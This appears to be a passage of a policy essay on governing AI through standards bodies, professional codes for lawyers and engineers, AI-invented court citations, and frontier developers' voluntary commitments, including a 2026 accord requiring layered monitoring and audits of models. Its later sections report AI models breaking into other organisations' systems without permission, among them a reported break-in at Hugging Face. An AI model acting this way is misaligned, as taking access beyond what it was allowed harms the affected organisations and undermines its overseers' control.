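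Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives several reasons for the delay. Standards bodies often have too little money for the task, and companies on their working groups have an incentive to keep requirements loose. The essay puts most weight on the gap between engineering and law, and few people know both fields well. Engineers think about how a system fails and how to test it, whereas lawyers think about who is responsible and what rights people have.

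The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and subject to human oversight. The most accurate system might be one that nobody can oversee effectively. The Act has no rule for that case, so whoever writes the standard has to decide what a company should do. CEN and CENELEC are late with the standards partly because the EU asked them to settle questions that its legislators had left open. A public agency with the same task could have been delayed too.

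White reported from a 2026 conference on AI standards that companies in the EU have complained they can't comply with the Act without the standards they were promised. At the same conference, David Bell of the British Standards Institution said AI was "testing the system like nothing else ever has".

### What gives a voluntary standard force

Nobody has to follow 42001, but a customer can make it binding by contract. A law firm could refuse to buy Tenet unless Harvey held a certificate of compliance, and cancel the contract if Harvey lost the certificate. A government that buys AI for its hospitals and tax offices could do the same on a much larger scale without passing a law. In March 2025, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, another standards body, approved a standard on how to buy AI systems.

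Contracts work best for customers with bargaining power. A lawyer who works alone can't dictate terms to a large AI company, and someone who downloads K3 to commit fraud has no customer who could insist on a certificate. Mueller and Yoo add that a company that falsely claims to follow a standard may be deceiving the public, and the US Federal Trade Commission can punish such deception. That threat applies only to companies that make the claim.

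A court can take a standard into account even if no contract mentions it. In American negligence law, someone who has suffered harm must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and courts often consult customs and standards to decide what reasonable care is. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary documents such as NIST's framework therefore already have some legal force. Suppose a widely used standard told suppliers of legal AI to recheck filing deadlines after every update. If Harvey skipped the check and a client lost a case because Tenet gave the wrong date, the client's lawyers could use the standard as evidence against Harvey.

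If Harvey had done the check, it could likewise use the standard in its defence, but it might still lose. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about cargo lost by a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found that the tug's operator had failed in its duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. An industry therefore can't fully protect itself by agreeing on a low standard.

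This is a good answer to the worry that companies will write lenient rules for themselves, but only where a lawsuit is likely. A pensioner who loses her savings to a criminal using a cloned voice probably can't find out which model the criminal used, let alone which standard its developer ignored.

EU law gives some standards extra force through a "presumption of conformity". The Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a particular law. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a "harmonised standard". Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the company, but it has to show that the system falls short. The European version of ISO/IEC 42001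 doesn't gain this status just by being a European standard.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but companies have other reasons to follow them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of some biometric systems, such as face recognition, can assess their own products if they follow the standards in full. Those that don't must have an outside body do the assessment. Small companies that can't afford to prove compliance in another way will in practice have to follow the standards.

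If the standards bodies don't deliver the standards, or if their work neglects fundamental rights, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption. The Commission would then need the technical knowledge it had hoped to get from the standards bodies.

### Who can afford to take part

Mueller and Yoo begin their argument about knowledge with the labour market, citing salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new doctorates in AI. Few agencies can match that. Standards bodies don't have to, because companies pay their own experts to take part. People who build AI systems have seen them fail and have tried different remedies, so they can tell a committee what works. The committee gets this expertise almost free, but the experts' employers have a stake in the result.

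Taking part is harder for those without a large company's resources. SC 42 holds two main meetings a year, and the hosts have included Beijing, Sunnyvale, Tokyo, Berlin, Seoul and Delhi. About half of the roughly 250 people who now attend do so online, which avoids the travel, but they still need time for calls between meetings and for reading long drafts. Mueller and Yoo note that large companies employ specialists who work only on standards and can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own. The two also cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that the main barriers for civil society groups include heavy demands on time, complicated procedures and industry dominance.

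Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have official links with SC 42. They can comment on drafts, but only countries can vote. Even a vote doesn't guarantee much influence. In 2020 the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya and Uganda all had one, but none of the committee's officers or project editors came from an African standards body. The same was true in 2022.

SC 42 has tried to learn from deployers. By 2024 it had collected more than 185 examples of how people use AI, and it has joint groups with the ISO committees for health and finance. These efforts bring in some of the dispersed knowledge that Hayek described. But 185 examples are few compared with the 170,000 models derived from Qwen alone, and none of the seven joint groups listed in the 2025 plan deals with legal services. A partner who has noticed that junior lawyers trust Tenet too much would have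 no obvious way to tell the committee.

Mueller and Yoo reply that groups such as medical AI developers can write their own standards when a general one doesn't suit them. That would bring in more specialised knowledge, but the groups they mention are made up of developers. Doctors, patients and people a system has wrongly turned down would still need someone to pay for their time.

### Whether a committee can decide how much bias is acceptable

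Some questions that reach standards committees have no technical answer. Suppose a tax office uses AI to look for fraud among two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 100 people have committed fraud, and in group B, 50 have. In each group, the system catches 80% of the fraudsters and flags 10% of the honest people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Honest people flagged | 90 | 95 |
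| Share of flagged people who are honest | 53% | 70% |

The system is fair by one measure, because an honest person has the same 10% chance of being flagged in either group. By another it is unfair to group B, because a larger share of the people flagged in that group are innocent. As long as fraud is more common in one group and the system makes mistakes, equalizing that share would generally require different error rates for the two groups. A committee of engineers can define both measures and explain how to calculate them, but their technical expertise doesn't determine which one matters more or whether 10% is too high.

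Public authorities have sometimes set numerical thresholds openly. In 1978, American agencies issued guidelines on hiring tests. As a rule of thumb, a test raises concern if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 50% of men and 38% of women pass, the ratio is 76%, and the employer may have to justify the test. No calculation shows that four-fifths is a better threshold than three-quarters, but people know who chose it and can ask them to change it.

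The agencies wrote those guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests. Just Security points out that neither the agencies nor Congress has produced an equivalent for AI hiring tools, so companies that use them are working out for themselves what counts as fair.

Mueller and Yoo accept that tests for bias contain judgments about how much discrimination to risk. They think an open committee can be a good place to negotiate those judgments if it includes people other than engineers. This is plausible when the affected groups can compromise, but less convincing when they can't, because nobody elected the committee and the people it excludes can't vote it out.

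A standards committee can help more with measuring whether a company is within a limit the regulator has chosen, but even there much work remains. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, told the conference White attended that standards "don't tell you how to measure good".

### Surmountable problems or a handover

Just Security's main objection is that regulated companies end up deciding what the law means. A law uses a general term, such as "accuracy", and leaves the details to a standard that doesn't exist yet. A company still has to show that it complies, so it writes down what it considers accurate enough. When someone complains, the court or regulator turns to the company's document because there is little else to consult. Over time, that document becomes the working definition of the legal duty.

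The essay illustrates the danger with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced it to stop before the harm had built up. The tax authority is a public body, which suggests that the danger comes from letting any organisation, public or private, assess itself.

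The essay proposes testing any rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. A standard from an independent committee could pass this test, even if the committee was private. The argument is therefore stronger against having no standards than against having private ones. Mueller and Yoo also want specific rules instead of vague duties, and they worry that uncertainty hurts small companies most.

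The two accounts differ more over whether the committee would be independent. Mueller and Yoo concede that companies may steer standards towards their own interests, or make them costly for smaller rivals, but reply that public rulemaking has the same problem. By one count, industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. Mueller and Yoo also argue that chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and the firms that build on their models want different things, and so keep one another in check.

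That check will probably work on questions such as whose data format becomes the standard, because one company's gain is another's loss. It is weaker on questions such as how much testing to require, since all of these companies might prefer less. Mueller and Yoo think fear of public anger and stricter laws would then restrain the companies. But the public would first have to notice that a standard was weak, and reading one costs 225 francs, which few people will pay.

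Mueller and Yoo's most promising remedy is to redefine consensus. They calculate that, under the usual definition, a committee could overrule civil society members who made up 15% of participants if nearly everyone else disagreed with them. Requiring consensus within each group of participants would prevent this. Mueller and Yoo also propose funding organizations that can't afford to attend. Just Security recommends that lawyers and engineers draft laws together, so that standards bodies get clearer instructions and regulators can challenge what companies tell them.

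These remedies would probably improve standards, but most would also take time. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that openness slows a committee, and a separate veto for consumer groups would slow it further. That is a problem for the wider case for private governance, which relies on private bodies being both quick and faithful to the public's concerns. SC 42 took more than four years to produce 42001, even without giving consumers a vote and on a subject much less divisive than how many innocent people a fraud detector should be allowed to flag.

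## Professional codes: duties on the people who build and use AI

A professional code sets duties for individual people, while a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations. If Tenet invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, a standard might require Harvey to find out why it did so, but the lawyer's professional code makes her answerable for what she filed.

A profession in the full sense controls who may enter it, owes duties to its clients and the public, and can discipline its members. American lawyers normally have to pass an exam and gain admission from a court. They must serve their clients' interests and be honest with judges, and they can lose their licences for serious misconduct. Software developers in most countries need no licence. They can join an association with a code of conduct, but they can keep working if it expels them.

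Professional codes are a promising answer to Hayek's knowledge problem because they leave the details to the person on the spot. A lawyer's duty of competence doesn't specify how to check an AI tool. A partner who knows that a junior colleague trusts Tenet too readily can read that colleague's work more closely, and no regulator needs to know this. When Harvey updates Tenet, the partner can change what she checks without any change to the duty.

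People who work directly with an AI system can still miss its errors. A lawyer who uses Tenet on her own cases may see too few answers to notice that it gets one filing deadline in 200 wrong. A code also depends on its members acting on what they notice, even when that is inconvenient or expensive.

### Codes for people who build AI

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted a code in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. The 1992 version, which Wright (2007) quotes in *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity*, asks members to evaluate computer systems thoroughly, including their possible risks. The 2018 version asks for extraordinary care with machine learning. It says that if members can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Read strictly, that counts against publishing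 the weights of a model like K3, because its developers can't recall the copies if a later reassessment finds new risks.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which also writes technical standards, has a code that puts the public's safety, health and welfare first. In 1999 the two bodies issued a joint code for software engineers, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. It forbids misleading claims about software and makes engineers responsible for finding, correcting and reporting errors. The preamble to its short version says that without details, the code's aspirations can become "high sounding but empty".

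Neither body can do much to a member who ignores its code. The harshest formal penalty is expulsion, and expelled members can still work in jobs that require no licence, as Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*.

### Whether the ACM code changes decisions

A code could still work by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas, many based on questions from a programmers'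 forum, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker programmed diesel cars to meet pollution limits only when they detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 said they would write software that evades tests, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

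This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 30 percentage points. The control group had also read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. And participants described what they would do in an imaginary job, where nobody could punish them for breaking the code.

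Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases could influence developers more than a professional code does, though these students may already have cared more about ethics.

Research on other codes is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list several earlier experiments, outside software development, in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. A later review, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), cites several studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. Mittelstadt describes a meta-analysis that may explain the disagreement. It found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect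 where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Many sets of AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks four things that make medical principles work. First, doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a legal duty of loyalty to the patient, whereas AI developers in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Second, medicine has centuries of experience behind its idea of a good doctor. Third, its ethics committees and professional boards have practice in applying broad principles to difficult cases. Fourth, negligent doctors can lose their careers, and patients can sue them.

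One reply is that medicine had to acquire these advantages. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, took a paternalistic view of patients and was much narrower than today's. Researchers adopted stricter rules on human experiments only after scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers could build a comparable profession over time.

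Mittelstadt thinks professional codes would be harder to apply to AI developers than to doctors. Large teams build AI systems, often across several countries, and can rarely trace a fault to one person. Developers may also never learn what a system did to the people it affected, whereas doctors often see quickly whether a treatment has harmed the patient.

### Licensing AI engineers

Mittelstadt nevertheless proposes licensing developers, starting with those who build high-risk systems such as face recognition for the police. He calls it a "regulatory oddity" that governments license professionals but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them.

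Software engineers have shown little interest in licences. The American council that writes engineers' licensing exams introduced a software exam in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the council dropped it in 2019. Most software jobs didn't require the licence, so few developers had a reason to get it.

The AI licensing proposals that Congress discussed in 2023 were for companies and their models. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND both supported licensing in Senate testimony, and a plan from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting.

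Licensing companies makes sense because a company decides when to release a model and can replace an engineer who objects. Individual licences would be more useful if the law required a licensed person to approve each release, as many building projects require a licensed engineer's approval. That person would then risk their career by approving a dangerous model. The company couldn't give the decision to someone without a licence, though it could still look for a more lenient licence holder.

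*The Engineer's Dilemma* (2025), a review of machine learning in construction, describes how engineering boards enforce codes and can require training in new methods. If the boards agree on guidelines, legislatures may turn them into law. But the boards rely on established knowledge about what makes a building safe. Experts on frontier AI still disagree about what evidence would show that a model is safe, so it isn't clear what a licensing exam for AI engineers should test. An American licence wouldn't bind the engineers who trained K3 in China, and it could keep out newcomers whose methods the examiners hadn't considered.

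### How lawyers' existing duties apply to AI

Lawyers are a better test of what codes can do because they already have licences and enforceable duties. The American Bar Association, a private body, writes model rules of conduct that become binding when a state adopts them. In July 2024 it published Formal Opinion 512, which gives non-binding advice on how its existing rules apply to generative AI.

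| Existing duty | What Opinion 512 expects of a lawyer who uses generative AI |
|---|---|
| Competence | Understand what the tool can and can't do, and check its output as closely as the task requires |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information in a tool that learns from its users |
| Communication | Tell clients about the use of AI if they ask, or if it would affect an important decision |
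| Candour to the court | Check citations and arguments before filing, and correct any false statement |
| Supervision | Set clear policies and make sure that staff follow them |
| Fees | When billing by the hour, charge only for the time actually spent |

The opinion came out 20 months after ChatGPT, which is not especially quick, but courts didn't need to wait for it. In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the decision, *Mata v. Avianca*, relied on existing duties and that appeals courts have since quoted it.

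Some courts have also added specific rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change that requires court filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the legal software company Clio argues that such rules are unnecessary because lawyers' duty to supervise people and tools applies to AI just as it applies to a typist or a junior colleague. Clio also expects rules aimed at AI to age badly. But a specific rule is hard to misunderstand, even for a lawyer in a hurry.

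### Invented citations in court

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. At the end of 2025 it held about 712 decisions, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

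The number of new cases in Charlotin's database now seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin may yet find more cases from recent months. The 2025 total and the figures for 2026 add up to only about 2,100, which suggests that he has added more than 200 earlier cases later. He attributes most of the fall to better AI tools. If he is right, professional discipline has had only a modest effect.

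Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Clio calculated from an earlier count that there was about one for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. But many of the filed cases wouldn't have involved an AI-assisted brief, and the database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about.

Penalties vary widely. People without a lawyer usually get a warning, while lawyers often pay a fine of a few thousand dollars. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, ordered 12 hours of training and cancelled the trial court's order. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

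Professional bodies can take much longer than judges to punish misuse of AI. In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer who was suing the city for a client filed a brief citing four non-existent cases. The city alerted the court about two weeks later, and that October the court ordered her to pay $7,500. Professional discipline required the local bar association to file a complaint, which a disciplinary board heard in March 2026. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely on 24 November 2026, partly for neglecting other clients. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) adds that she had paid none of the penalty by the time of the hearing.

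The Ohio case also shows how much a professional code can depend on the state. A private association brought the complaint, but only a public court could take away the lawyer's right to practise. In Ontario, the profession does more of this work itself through the Law Society, which licenses lawyers under statutory powers. In June 2026, Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reported what an expert called the largest such costs award by any Canadian court or tribunal.

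### Why fake citations are easy to catch

A fake citation is unusually easy to detect because anyone can look up whether a case exists, and the opponent who receives the brief gains by finding mistakes. Some judges now expect opponents to check citations. Robert's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (2026) reports that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to notice and report the other side's fake citations.

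Other AI mistakes are harder to see. Hicks describes research by Harvey that found even the strongest models sometimes write briefs that concede points unnecessarily, drop good arguments or rely on decisions that a court has set aside. An opponent has a strong reason to expose a fake case but no reason to point out a concession that helps him. Hicks's remedy for weak arguments is a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Codes are supposed to use this local knowledge, but if the lawyer doesn't apply it, the client may never find out.

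Contracts and private advice get even less scrutiny, because they may never reach a judge. If Tenet overlooks a clause in a lease, the mistake could go unnoticed for years. The fall in fake citations is therefore weak evidence that lawyers check the rest of their AI-assisted work.

### Doctors and the makers of their tools

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information such as their training data and evaluation methods. It would keep the usual malpractice standards for doctors, lawyers and engineers, according to VentureBeat. A selective list of enacted laws that the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated in August does not include the bill.

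If an AI tool misses a tumour on a scan and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient could still sue the radiologist for malpractice under the bill, but a developer that had made the required disclosures could have a defence. This is reasonable if the radiologist could have spotted the tumour with ordinary care. It is less reasonable if the tool fails on one type of scanner in a way that no single doctor would notice but the developer could have discovered, since the developer is better placed to find errors that recur across hospitals.

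It is also less clear what a doctor's licence certifies when AI does much of the thinking. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests narrower licences for particular ways of working with AI, or licences whose holders are strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Strict liability would give a radiologist a strong reason to check the AI's output, but it might also lead her to stop using a tool that finds more tumours than she does.

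### People the codes don't reach

Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves, according to Hicks, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Professional discipline doesn't reach people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose. Many of them turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, so restricting legal AI to lawyers would protect lawyers' incomes partly at these people's expense.

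Many deployers aren't members of a profession either. A manager who uses AI to reject job applicants usually needs no licence, nor does a shopkeeper who uses it to read customers' expressions on camera. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) notes that lay users and autonomous AI agents increasingly do professional work such as giving legal and medical advice. If an agent gives bad medical advice that no doctor has reviewed, there may be no professional to discipline.

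Employees may know their duty and still have little power to act on it. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software workers about whether business priorities interfered with ethical considerations. Of the 22 whose priority was meeting deadlines, 14 said they did, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. These groups are small, but the Volkswagen emissions case suggests the same problem. Engineers there objected to their managers but didn't go to the authorities, and McNamara and colleagues cite an estimate that the excess pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone.

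Even lawyers, who have licences to protect, give way to pressure. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said a brief containing false citations had reached him at the last minute, but he accepted responsibility for it. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken the rules of conduct but fined only the colleagues, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

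Professional codes give the least protection to people who aren't the professional's clients. Lawyers' enforceable duties run mainly to their clients and the courts. The ACM code asks members to consider everyone their work affects, but the ACM can't make them do so. A pensioner who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam isn't a client of the engineer who built the voice model. He may have broken the ACM code, if he is a member, but she is unlikely to learn his name, and expelling him wouldn't return her money.

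## Self-regulation by the frontier developers

A professional body can expel an engineer, but his employer still decides when to release a model. Frontier developers could instead try to discipline each other. President Trump gave reporters a reason for this on 29 September 2026, after meeting the heads of several AI companies. He said that AI models are very complex and that it is very hard for anyone to get into them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This is close to the knowledge problem, and it suggests that the people best able to police a developer are those who build similar models. Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

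### Why rivals might police one another

A serious accident at one developer could hurt the others, because customers might stop trusting AI companies in general and Congress might pass a strict law that applied to all of them. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. If the developers form an association, it can punish a careless member by expelling it, provided membership is valuable, for instance because banks and hospitals buy only from members.

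But each company pays for its own precautions, while its rivals share the benefit. Suppose there are n developers, and a serious accident at any of them would cost each one L. A precaution costs a developer c a year and lowers its yearly chance of an accident by p. A developer that looks only at its own accounts will take the precaution if

c < pL,

while the developers would all gain from taking it together if

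c < npL.

If an accident would cost each of six developers $5 billion, a precaution by one developer that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $50 million to that developer and $300 million to the industry. A precaution that costs $100 million would therefore be good for the industry, but every developer would prefer to leave it to the others. An association could change this with fines. If it caught half of the companies that skipped the precaution, it would have to fine them more than $100 million each.

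The formula leaves out harm to people outside the industry. If an accident would also do $100 billion of damage to the public, the same precaution is worth $1 billion a year to the public. Even a perfectly disciplined association would have no commercial reason to require a precaution that cost $500 million, although the public would gain from it.

Competition can weaken the incentive further, because a company may win customers from a rival that has an accident and careful testing delays a launch. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the models hacked into Hugging Face. Executives had wanted faster testing, and it went ahead without adequate security checks.

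In September, Elon Musk proposed a more direct form of mutual policing, in which rival companies would test each other's models before release, according to *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026). Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to look hard. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results. Testing unreleased models would be riskier because it would show a competitor what the company was about to sell. A rival could also exaggerate a fault to delay a launch, or overlook one in the hope of similar treatment.

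### The promises of 2023

The White House had already tried voluntary promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed, among other things, to test their models before release, protect model weights from theft and publicly report flaws and risks. President Biden called this a promising step but said that managing the risks would also take new laws, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth company to sign a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

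James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media doubted at the time that the companies would keep their word. He told O'Brien and Miller that many technology companies had not lived up to earlier voluntary pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

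These scores probably understate what the companies did, because a company might protect its weights well and say little about how. But outsiders could not tell that company from one that had done nothing, so a careless company risked little by signing.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the signatories, founded the Frontier Model Forum soon after the July announcement. According to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, its aims included safety research, advice on good practice and sharing information with lawmakers. An association with those aims can quickly spread knowledge between companies, but it isn't set up to punish members.

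### Safety frameworks and their revisions

Developers also made promises of their own in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to write one.

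Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that self-regulation by developers came before government regulation and has had real effects. He points out that Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release. It gave the model only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, and widened access in July after the federal government agreed. Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses since 2019, and in one of them refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras.

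The Anthropic case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety. The Microsoft figure is harder to interpret because the number of cases doesn't show how often the reviewers said no.

Developers have also loosened their frameworks as they came under pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The next month, Anthropic loosened its security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The new wording no longer required protection against theft of model weights by some employees who already had access to systems that handle them.

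In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more basic promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures would be adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy relied more on published risk reports, such as the one whose reasoning METR found inadequate.

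Each of these changes may have been sensible by itself, since stopping insiders is very hard and a cautious company that falls behind may only leave the lead to a careless one. But the formula predicts that reasoning. A framework that a company can rewrite when its rivals speed up protects the public least during a race, when the public most needs protection.

The heads of the companies seem to see the problem. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If they meant it, an agreement binding all their companies could let each one be more careful than it would risk being alone.

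### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The agreement that followed 17 days later didn't slow anyone down. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social, as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Besides Trump, the signatories were:

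- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the chipmaker
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI

Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among them, and neither was any Chinese developer. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

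1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
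4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the text, it may make sense over time to turn the four steps into law, but the companies will take them anyway.

The third layer goes further than California's SB 53, which requires no outside audit. The companies promised this layer more than a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. The first layer also responds to real events. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

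The accord's main weakness is that it sets no standard for how good the controls have to be. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring worked as intended even if the company had designed it to do very little. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditor's findings also go to a committee of the company's own board, so a company could comply fully with the accord without showing an audit to its customers, the government or its rivals, leaving rivals unable to police its compliance.

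The accord has no legal force of its own. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that no one announced a way to enforce it. General law may still have some effect. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in that relies partly on a Californian law against computer misuse. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which could punish a company for advertising audits it had skipped.

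The threat of federal legislation is also weaker than it was in 2023, because Trump opposes a federal law and Congress is deadlocked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The states are a more serious threat. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, California published proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

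Companies have continued to make voluntary promises. On 4 December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

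### The planned Standards Authority

On 14 July, Hassabis had proposed a stronger measure, an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. AI companies would fund the body, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

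Under his plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, companies would have to complete it before deploying a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. This requirement would deal with free-riding, because a company that refused to take part would lose the American market.

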